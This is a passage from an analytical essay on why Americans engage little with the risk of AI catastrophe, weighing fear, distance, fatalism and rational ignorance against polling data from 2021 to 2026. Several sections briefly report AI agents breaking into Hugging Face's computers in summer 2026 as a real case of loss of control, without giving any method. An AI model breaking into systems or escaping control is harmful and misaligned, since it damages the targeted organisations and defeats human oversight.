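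However, making a danger personal may not make people treat it as political. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. For example, a worker worried about AI might spend her evenings on an accounting course but never contact her member of Congress.

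### Killer robots

One objection to the claim that people have no picture of AI catastrophe is that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have supplied pictures for decades. People tend to judge an event as more likely when it comes easily to mind, which is known as the availability heuristic, so these films should make the danger seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war had this effect on its viewers, at least for a while.

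Trippenbach and colleagues reply that such films help audiences imagine a loss of control but also present it as fantasy. After seeing enough heroes and robot armies on screen, people may come to see AI takeover as no more real than a superhero villain. They did not test this claim, though it sounds right to many people who have tried to raise the subject in conversation.

An experiment that Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000 gives some reason to doubt this view. Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl at a shopping mall. Those who became absorbed in the story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it, such as beliefs about how common such attacks are. Labelling the story as fiction did not weaken this link. But the story was set in an ordinary place, and readers might find it easier to keep a story about a time-travelling robot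 separate from real life. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have persuaded them, or people who distrust such weapons may enjoy films about them.

Films could also leave audiences who take them seriously with the wrong picture of AI risk. Tversky and Kahneman noted that once people settle on one compelling scenario, they find it hard to imagine others. Someone who expects rebellious machines to have metal skeletons may not recognise the danger in office software that copies a password.

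### What the summer of 2026 should have changed

Most of this evidence comes from studies of memory, arithmetic and dangers other than AI, but events in 2026 allow a more direct test. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Experiments later supported him. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder had New Haven residents watch edited television news for a week. Viewers whose broadcasts included extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to see defence as a more important problem.

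In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, which gave journalists a real case of loss of control to report, with a date and a named victim. If people had disengaged because the danger felt distant, more of them should then have searched for information about AI risk, talked about it and ranked it higher among their concerns. The increase should have come within weeks of the news and been largest among people who heard about the break-in. One version of the fear account instead predicts that the alarming news drove away people who felt powerless.

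The break-in can also help tell these explanations apart, because it harmed a company and not anyone's family. If people had only lacked an example, the break-in should have been enough to get their attention. If they attend mainly to dangers that affect them or someone close to them, it should have had little effect, and news about layoffs or about chatbots and children should have had more.

A rise in attention wouldn't prove the distance account. People who had never heard of the danger would also respond to news about it, as would people who had thought AI too weak to escape control and now had good reason to reconsider. AI became a higher priority for American voters during 2026, but for this test the timing of the rise matters more than its size. If it was already well under way in the spring, break-ins that summer can't have started it.

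## The view that people see nothing useful they could do

Denise could be calm enough to read about AI and able to picture the danger, and still leave the article unread because she can't think of anything useful to do afterwards. She has one vote, no technical training and an office to run. If that is why people disengage, neither a gentler warning nor a more vivid one would help much. People give different reasons for thinking they can do nothing useful: one person's knowledge changes nothing, the government will handle it, nobody can stop AI anyway, or the people giving the warnings have something to sell.

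### What an hour of reading is worth

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for voters to stay uninformed, an idea known as rational ignorance. Suppose the next president will set AI policy, and the better candidate's policy would be worth $10,000 to Denise. Suppose her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, roughly what Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated for voters in a few of the closest states in 2008. Voting for the better candidate is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she values her time at $20 an hour, that justifies about a fifth of a second of reading. Even this overstates the value of reading, which helps only if it changes her vote.

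The chance would still be worth little to her if her own life were at stake. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess a regulation. At that value, even if the wrong president meant certain death for her, the same one in ten million chance would be worth $1.30 to her, or about four minutes of reading.

Nobody does this calculation before reading a newspaper. Downs needed only the weaker claim that people learn from experience where effort is useful, and tend not to study subjects on which their opinion has no effect. That would explain how people can be very concerned about AI and know little about it, since telling a pollster about a worry takes seconds. By itself it doesn't explain why AI ranks below inflation, because Denise's vote has just as little effect on inflation. But she learns about prices whenever she buys groceries, and about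 health care from her mother's bills, while she learns nothing about loss of control over AI in her ordinary week.

The standard objection is that the same calculation implies people shouldn't vote. Driving to a polling station costs far more than a tenth of a cent, yet nearly two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2024, and many gave up their weekends to campaign.

One reply is that people vote out of duty. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term for this to the sum in 1968, which looks ad hoc, since a large enough sense of duty can explain any turnout. But there is some independent evidence for it. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of households. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter and 31.5% among those whose letter reminded them of their civic duty. It reached 37.8% when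 the letter listed who in the neighbourhood had voted before and promised an update after the election. So duty motivates people much more when others are watching. Unlike voting, reading the UN panel's brief on loss of control leaves no record that Denise's neighbours could look up.

Another reply is that voters care about other people. If the better policy is worth $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans, and Denise gives a stranger's dollar a thousandth of the weight of her own, her vote is worth about $340 to her. That easily covers the drive. But an hour's reading would be worth $20 only if it had about a 6% chance of moving her vote to the better candidate. Voters often take the shortcut of asking which party is better on an issue, but that doesn't help with AI. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that few Americans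 in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it. A voter who sees no difference between the parties has little reason to expect that reading will change her choice.

Both replies therefore explain why people vote better than they explain why anyone would study. They also suggest where to look for engagement. One person counts for far more at a town council meeting about a data centre than in a presidential election, so if Downs was right, people should be more active on local AI questions than on national ones. (The distance account predicts the same, since a data centre down the road is easy to picture.)

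### Leaving it to the government

Downs's voters stay ignorant because learning about an issue takes more effort than it is worth to them, but they would accept the knowledge if it took no effort. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay proposed instead that people who feel unable to understand an issue come to prefer not knowing about it. In their account, these people feel helpless and so depend on the government to deal with the issue. Doubting an institution they depend on is unpleasant, so they trust it more. They then avoid news that could disturb that trust, and so stay ignorant.

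They tested parts of this chain in five studies. The effect size d in the table is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Participants | What the researchers compared | What differed | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 Canadian students | Simple and complex accounts of two experimental kinds of fusion power | Trust in government to manage them | 0.61 |
| 46 Canadian students | Simple and complex accounts of a biofuel | Sense that the public depends on government | 0.68 |
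| | | Trust in government to manage it | 0.61 |
| 163 Americans | People who found energy policy more or less complex, when told that oil would last only 40 years | Wish not to know about the shortage | 0.62 |
| 197 Americans | Simple and complex accounts of the economy, among people hit hardest by the recession | Avoidance of articles with gloomy headlines | 0.34 |
| 58 Canadians | Simple and complex accounts of the economy | Helplessness | 0.74 |
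| | | Sense of dependence on government | 0.66 |
| | | Trust in government | 0.75 |
| | | Wish to avoid the subject | 0.72 |

The study of 58 Canadians, run in the spring of 2010 after the financial crisis, is the only one that covers the whole chain. Half the participants read a plain description of how the economy works and half read a difficult one. They then ticked which of 18 things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing vegetables or walking other people's dogs. Readers of the difficult text ticked 5.1 on average and the others ticked 7.2. The difficult text also made people more inclined to agree that they would rather "turn a blind eye" to the economy. The effect size was 0.72, which means that the average reader of the difficult text wanted to avoid the subject more than about 76% of those who read the plain one.

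These are large effects for one page of difficult prose, and the true effects are probably smaller. With 48 people in two equal groups, a gap must be about 0.58 or more to be statistically significant, and the fusion study found 0.61. With 46 people the threshold is 0.59, and the effect on trust was also 0.61. When small studies barely reach significance, researchers who repeat them with more people usually find smaller effects. In a related experiment, Kay and others reported in 2008 that people who feel less in control believe more strongly in a controlling God. A decade later, Suzanne Hoogeveen, Kay himself and others repeated the work with more people in the United States and the Netherlands and found no such effect.

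The order of the steps is also partly guesswork, because Shepherd and Kay varied only the difficulty of the text and measured helplessness, dependence, trust and avoidance one after another in a single sitting. They did not record what participants read. In the study of 197 Americans, participants rated headlines believing their ratings would decide which article they got. That is closer to behaviour than a survey answer, but it is still a stated preference.

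Two results limit how far the idea applies to AI. People who found energy policy complex were more inclined to avoid learning about it when they read that oil would last 40 years, but not reliably so when they read that it would last 240. Among people the recession had hardly affected, the difficult text increased interest in the gloomy articles instead of reducing it (d = 0.32). The chain seems to need a threat that feels close, so Shepherd and Kay's explanation wouldn't apply to people who ignore AI because it feels remote.

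### Can people lean on a government they distrust?

The larger difficulty is that most Americans don't trust their government to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do so, up from 62% two years earlier. Fox News found a smaller drop in confidence among voters, from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

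This doesn't refute the idea outright, because the chain requires trust to rise, not to be high. Among the 58 Canadians, trust averaged 3.7 on a nine-point scale after the plain text and 4.9 after the difficult one, so even the more trusting group fell just short of the midpoint. Similarly, the Americans who find AI most baffling might have somewhat more confidence in the government than everyone else, even if most of them have little. Pollsters could check this by comparing confidence in the government between people who score well on a quiz about AI and people who score badly.

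The trend is harder to reconcile with the theory. AI became more powerful and more urgent between 2024 and 2026, which should have made people lean on the government more, but confidence fell. The figures by party suggest a simpler explanation, that people judged the government largely by who was running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that the share of Democrats who lacked confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. A general feeling of dependence would not have pushed the two parties in opposite directions.

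Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* summarises a review in which Kay and Justin Friesen name four conditions that lead people to defend the system they live under: a threat to it, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and a feeling of little personal control. AI arguably meets all four. But Kay also says that people who justify the status quo go beyond grudging acceptance and come to see it "as what should be", and Americans do not see AI policy that way. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told them that there was "no handling of the issue" beyond letting companies do what they want.

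So at most about a third of Americans, those who don't report a lack of confidence, could be comfortably relying on the government. More people probably depend on it without feeling reassured. In the same October poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If that figure and the 67% from February both held at once, at least 47% of adults wanted the government to do a job they doubted it could do well. Such people may well stop reading about the problem out of discouragement, rather than to protect their faith in the government.

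### The belief that nobody can stop it

Denise's chance of preventing harm from AI depends on whether her efforts change what her country does, and whether what her country does changes the outcome. Downs's argument is about her influence on policy. A fatalist thinks the policy wouldn't matter, because AI will come whatever anyone does. Fatalism is the more discouraging belief. People can overcome the weakness of a single vote by organising, but if the fatalist is right, ten million people marching on Washington would achieve no more than Denise would alone.

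It is hard to say how many people believe that nothing can be done about AI. Expecting to use AI more doesn't mean believing that nobody could stop its spread. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes the public as seeing that spread as "all but inevitable", but bases this on an Ipsos poll in which 63% of adults said that AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more in future. Similarly, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and added, "I can just see that happening." That is a forecast about his job, and it doesn't show whether he thinks Congress could prevent it.

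Another possible example is the 17% of Americans who told Politico's pollsters in September 2026 that they were "almost certain" AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) calls this group fatalistic in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the question was about how dangerous AI is, and someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still push for action to prevent it. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people more options that month, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down.

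Those answers are some evidence that the public doesn't see AI as unstoppable, but they don't rule out fatalism, because someone can want a pause and be sure it will never happen. Pollsters usually ask what AI companies should do and seldom ask whether any government could make them do it. Until pollsters ask the second question more often, nobody can give a good estimate of how common fatalism is.

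The evidence is better on where people could have picked up this view. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Industry witnesses presented the development of AI as inevitable, and one senator concluded that a pause was not going to happen. Leach, a critic of the industry, argues that building ever larger general-purpose systems is a choice made by powerful people at a small number of companies.

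The most common argument for inevitability is the race with China. According to this argument, if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will build the same systems, so the United States would lose its lead and nobody would be safer. Trump has used this argument against a slowdown. It could discourage people who have no interest in beating China, because it implies that even a complete political victory at home would be useless. The public doesn't seem to put competition first. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, while 8 in 10 said the same about human control.

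Saying that a pause in AI development is impossible can also help make it so. A senator who believes it won't propose a pause, and voters who never hear one proposed conclude that it can't be done. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued against this resignation in 2022. She pointed out that people have held back other technologies that promised large rewards, such as human cloning. Sceptics answer that a rival would gain little from cloning people but could gain a great deal from more capable AI.

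The nearest evidence on whether fatalism makes people do less comes from research on climate change. In a 2019 study, Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to change their habits or pay to limit it. Unwillingness to act may also lead to fatalism, since believing it's too late gives people who don't want to pay an excuse not to.

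Events in September 2026 weakened the case that the AI race is inevitable, at least on the American side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. If fatalism had been holding many people back, hearing this from the leaders of AI companies should have encouraged some of them to act, provided they believed what they heard.

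### Warnings from the people who build it

Most Americans don't trust the heads of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in them (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while only 3% had a lot. In August 2023, 82% of voters already said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026). Gallup (2026) asked about businesses of all kinds and also found that most people had little or no trust in them to use AI responsibly, and that trust had declined.

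Some critics think the warnings serve the companies. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when their leaders declared their own models dangerous, and that midterm elections were weeks away. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the companies were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet, which makes it harder for smaller competitors to raise money. Trump went further and called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

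The companies replied briefly. Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's reply is weak evidence of its motives, because a company that wanted rules to keep competitors out would also have asked for them for years. OpenAI's is stronger evidence, since a pause costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. But good publicity before a stock market listing might make up for the losses from a brief pause.

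Mixed motives are likely, and they affect how much someone like Denise, who can't check the technical argument, should learn from a warning, though they don't make it false. Suppose she initially sees a 20% chance that the danger is serious. She thinks a company would be 90% likely to warn her if it were serious and 60% likely if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. The company's warning should then raise her estimate to about 27%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a professor with nothing to sell, who would also be 90% likely to warn her if the danger were serious but only 10% likely if it weren't. That warning should raise her estimate from 20% to about 69%.

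A self-interested warning is therefore weak evidence of danger, though it gives no reason to think AI is safe. People have also heard other kinds of warning. The accusation of commercial motives doesn't fit Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic to call for a pause, and it fits Yoshua Bengio poorly, since he has urged researchers to leave the leading companies.

Distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to make most Americans dismiss the danger. In Politico's poll, only 26% thought the warnings were a stunt, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Together with the Quinnipiac figure, this suggests that at least 48% of adults distrust the leaders of AI companies without regarding their warnings as marketing. The two views are compatible, since people who think a chemical plant's managers are dishonest don't usually conclude that the chemicals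 are harmless, and they may worry more because of who is in charge.

Distrust of this kind seems to make people want outside control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But somebody has to enforce such standards. In Pew's February survey, 59% of adults lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it, so at least 26% lacked confidence in both. Someone in that group may be worried about AI and want strict rules, yet not expect anyone to make them work.

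## What polls from 2021 to 2026 show about public engagement

According to the fourth account, people aren't avoiding AI risk. Its proponents think that most people have heard the warnings and reached a view, and that few campaign about AI because few people campaign about anything. Some say the public already wants regulation that politicians haven't supplied. Others say ordinary people have rightly judged catastrophe unlikely.

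### People who have made up their minds

Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that most Americans are paying attention to AI "and what they see concerns them", according to the Miami Herald's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI*. In the centre's survey of 1,330 citizens, released in May 2026, nearly two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fewer than one in five expected AI to do the country good over the next decade, and more than twice as many expected harm.

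But having an opinion is weak evidence of paying attention. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and his co-authors asked people around Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion, although no such act existed. Denise could tell Annenberg that the government has done too little about AI without being able to name anything it has done.

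The claim that people are right to dismiss the danger comes mostly from critics who call the alarm a technopanic. The media scholar Alice Marwick used that word in 2008 for the fear that predators were hunting children on MySpace. In 2013 the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that such panics recur because older people distrust what younger people use, bad news sells, and some companies and campaigners profit from fear. In 2015 Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, whose think tank takes money from technology companies, wrote that in a typical panic campaigners raise an alarm and the press amplifies it, but people use the technology anyway and the fear fades. Among many older examples, an American paediatrician reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

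The critics have identified a real pattern, but they choose examples in which the alarm proved false. They cite radio dramas and comic books but leave out leaded petrol and asbestos, where the alarm was justified. A fair estimate of how often such alarms are false would have to count both kinds. The last stage of the cycle also depends on people living with a technology and finding that it does little harm. People could learn this about radio, but nobody can learn by experience that AI will not cause a catastrophe that could happen only once.

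In September 2026, 25% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. Another 35% were "somewhat concerned", an answer that someone who put the chance at 2% might well give. A Politico poll from the same month asked more directly how likely the danger was, and about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That leaves roughly a third who might agree with the critics that catastrophe is unlikely, though this group includes anyone who had no idea.

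### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021: does the growing use of AI in daily life make them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? The answers below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
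| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and its makers signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The figure has barely changed in the three years since.

People's feelings may still have changed, because the question records which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is. Denise would have answered "more concerned" in 2023 because of the faked video, and she would give the same answer in 2026 with her nephew out of work. Pew also finished its 2026 interviews on 28 June, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers.

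Answers to other questions did change. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI grew from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup, however, found that attitudes improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults.

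Only some of these surveys cover the summer's incidents. Quinnipiac repeated its question in late September, after the break-ins and a round of public warnings, and 53% answered "more harm than good", almost the same as in March. But that question is about daily life, which a break-in at a software company doesn't affect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a fast rise in concern that same month. In its survey, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

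American concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then rose much less, if at all, depending on the poll question. More Americans worry about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans rated 16 possible concerns about AI. They rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest, above superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything). People who rated one concern highly tended to rate the others highly, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A rating of concern about AI takeover may therefore mostly reflect a person's general unease about AI. How much participants thought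 they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were.

### What people want done

Most Americans have wanted more AI regulation for as long as they have been this worried, and the majority is growing. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that two-thirds wanted more regulation, up six points from December, and only 12% wanted less. Majorities of frequent AI users (62%) and people who say they love the technology (57%) also wanted more.

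Most Americans also want AI developed more slowly. In late September, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. In March, more people wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it (CBS News, 2026).

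Voters agree less when the questions are specific. In May, they split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act alone (Fox News, 2026). Most Democrats wanted to coordinate, while most Republicans wanted to act alone.

These figures support the view that the public has made up its mind, at least about the general direction. They also show that people can want AI regulated without making AI a priority. Together, Navigator's October figures imply that at least 45% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI but left AI out of their five priorities. Voters who did want to act on the issue would struggle to find a party to vote for. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July whose AI policies people agreed with, 51% said neither party's.

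### AI's rise up the list in 2026

In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans naming AI as one of their five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue on the list grew as much that year. The share rose by about half a point a month until August, then by five points a month. If each sample was about 1,000 people, as in December, each increase between polls was larger than chance would usually produce.

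Even so, AI was only level with crime and taxes in October, behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

How far AI trails other issues in polls depends on how many issues people can name. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the results. But in AP-NORC's October poll, 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026), and about 4 in 10 voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026).

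| What the pollster asked for | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, in the voter's own words (Pew Research Center, July) | under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Five priorities from a list (Navigator Research, October) | 21% | Inflation, 61% |
| Most important issues for one's vote (EconoTimes, October) | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| High priorities for Congress (Sanders and Catalini, October) | about 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |

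When polls let people choose more answers, the share choosing AI rises from less than a seventh of the leading concern's share to about half of it, though some of that rise is due to the polls' later dates. This pattern would be expected if many people ranked AI fourth or seventh among their concerns and hardly anyone ranked it first.

Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war topped Gallup's ranking of midterm issues, so AI was not among the leaders. Gallup also asked about the construction of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. EconoTimes reports that 30% of voters called it extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. That is high for a type of building, but voters rated each issue separately and didn't have to choose between them.

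In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would be most important to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, which was a fair reading of the polls at the time.

Salience and concern often don't move together, and AI's salience tripled in ten months while concern hardly changed. In April 2026, 24% of Americans told the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) that the Iran war was the issue that mattered most to them. By July only 10% said so because more people ranked other issues above it, even though opinion of the war had worsened and the share who thought the United States had achieved its goals had fallen from 21% to 12%. With AI, salience rose instead, which wouldn't have required a large change in opinion. For the share to go from 7% to 21%, only 14 voters in every hundred had to move AI into their top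 five, and some of them may have ranked it sixth already.

### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

Salience started to climb steeply after August, which fits the distance account's prediction that a real case of AI agents escaping control would draw attention. It also climbed after the September warnings, when heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Contrary to one version of the fear account, the news did not drive the public away on balance, though some frightened people may have withdrawn while others became more engaged.

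However, the rise began before the break-ins. AI was already rising fastest in Blue Rose Research's March ranking, and Navigator's share had grown by four points before it began to rise steeply. The summer's events could have sped up the trend.

The events can't fully explain the steep part, because too much else happened that autumn. Ortutay and Sanders describe the company leaders' appeals, President Trump's pushback against a slowdown and the fights over data centres in major political races, all within a few weeks of one another. Data centres may explain much of the steep part. In a survey that ended on 4 October, 61% of voters disliked elected officials' support for building them nearby and 8% liked it, according to Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*. Energy prices in September were 20.4% higher than a year before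 (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*), so voters had a reason to resent anything that uses a lot of electricity. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's effect on the environment over the same year.

A voter who is angry about her electricity bill and one who has read about loss of control both choose "AI" from Navigator's list, and the 21% figure doesn't show how many voters have each concern.

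Britain is a rough comparison because it had no midterm elections. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September 2026 that worry was growing there too, after a week of warnings about AI. This makes it more likely that the warnings themselves had some effect, but that effect would be on concern, whereas the puzzle in America is about salience.

Pollsters could go back to the people who newly ranked AI among their priorities and ask them why, or compare voters who had heard of the break-ins with voters who hadn't. They could also wait until early 2027, when the advertisements will have stopped but the data centres will still be there. If the campaign pushed AI up the list, AI should slip back down then.

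### What people have done

There is much less evidence about what people do about AI than about what they think of it, and it should be compared with ordinary levels of political engagement. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), which surveyed 3,915 likely voters in the last days of October, found that 11% said they had been to a rally or other event for a candidate in their state that year. The share among all adults is probably lower, because likely voters are more politically active and people tend to exaggerate their participation. When so few people attend events even for candidates in an election year, large marches about AI would be surprising. It is also common not to follow the news. The Marquette poll found that 45% of adults had heard nothing at all about a housing bill that had just passed Congress.

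Protests about AI risk have been small. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of what the caption calls "a small group" with placards outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, though one photograph can't establish the total turnout.

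Contacts with government show a similar pattern, as far as anyone can count them. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in early 2025, it received a little over 10,000. A 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, drew about 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of those were fake, which is a reason to distrust any campaign's claim to have generated a large number of messages. The remaining 4 million or so are still hundreds of times as many as the AI plan drew.

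Data centres are the exception. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm, counted 142 local groups in 24 states organising against them by the spring of 2025, and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion in under a year. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of respondents opposed having a data centre in their own community. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that the public's acceptance of AI is tested once AI has "a physical address", as EconoTimes reported.

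Rational ignorance and the distance account both predict this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that people are helpless or indifferent about AI in general, because they organise quite readily when there is a vote to win and a meeting to attend. But they mostly organise over electricity, water and noise, so their effort is weak evidence of how they would respond to the danger of losing control of AI.

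Search data is harder to interpret. Few people searched for AI regulation until the suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. A count of searches from August to October 2026 would help show whether the people who moved AI into their top five also looked for information about it, or simply picked it from the list because it had been on the news.

The best figures on people avoiding information cover news in general. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. Of those who avoid it, 39% said that it damages their mood and 20% that there is nothing they can do with the information. The fear and powerlessness explanations therefore each apply to some people, though more cited mood. AI news may be different because it is often about new products or cures. Also, someone who turns off the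 television to avoid news of the war in Iran misses the AI story too, without having set out to avoid it.

### Britain and the rest of the world

British opinion in 2026 looked much like American opinion. Ipsos published *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* that year. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October that half of Britons use AI every week and that their concerns centre on privacy and trust. Worried people in both countries still use AI. In the Rutgers survey of Americans, 48% of daily users said AI worried them, almost the same as the 50% of all adults who did.

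Elsewhere people are often hopeful. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 80% of Indonesian respondents said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as Indonesia its respondents are richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People in China may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes.

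Horror at the idea of extinction is unlikely to be the main thing that keeps people from engaging with AI risk, because people everywhere are afraid to die and yet the countries differ so much. Most people in Indonesia who don't read about AI takeover probably expect AI to make their lives better, and they can expect this without avoiding anything. Recent economic experience may be one reason, since people whose incomes have grown quickly along with new technology have grounds to expect the next technology to help them too. There is a similar pattern within the United States. In Navigator's October survey, people who felt secure about their own finances or the country's economy were more hopeful than anxious about AI by 44% to 29%, while people who felt uneasy about either were more anxious than hopeful by 49% to 23%.

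### How the question shapes the answer

Many people agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group of Americans whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. In another group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. These results can't both reflect what most Americans thought. Polls on AI include many proposals that sound sensible and have no stated drawback, so they will tend to show high support.

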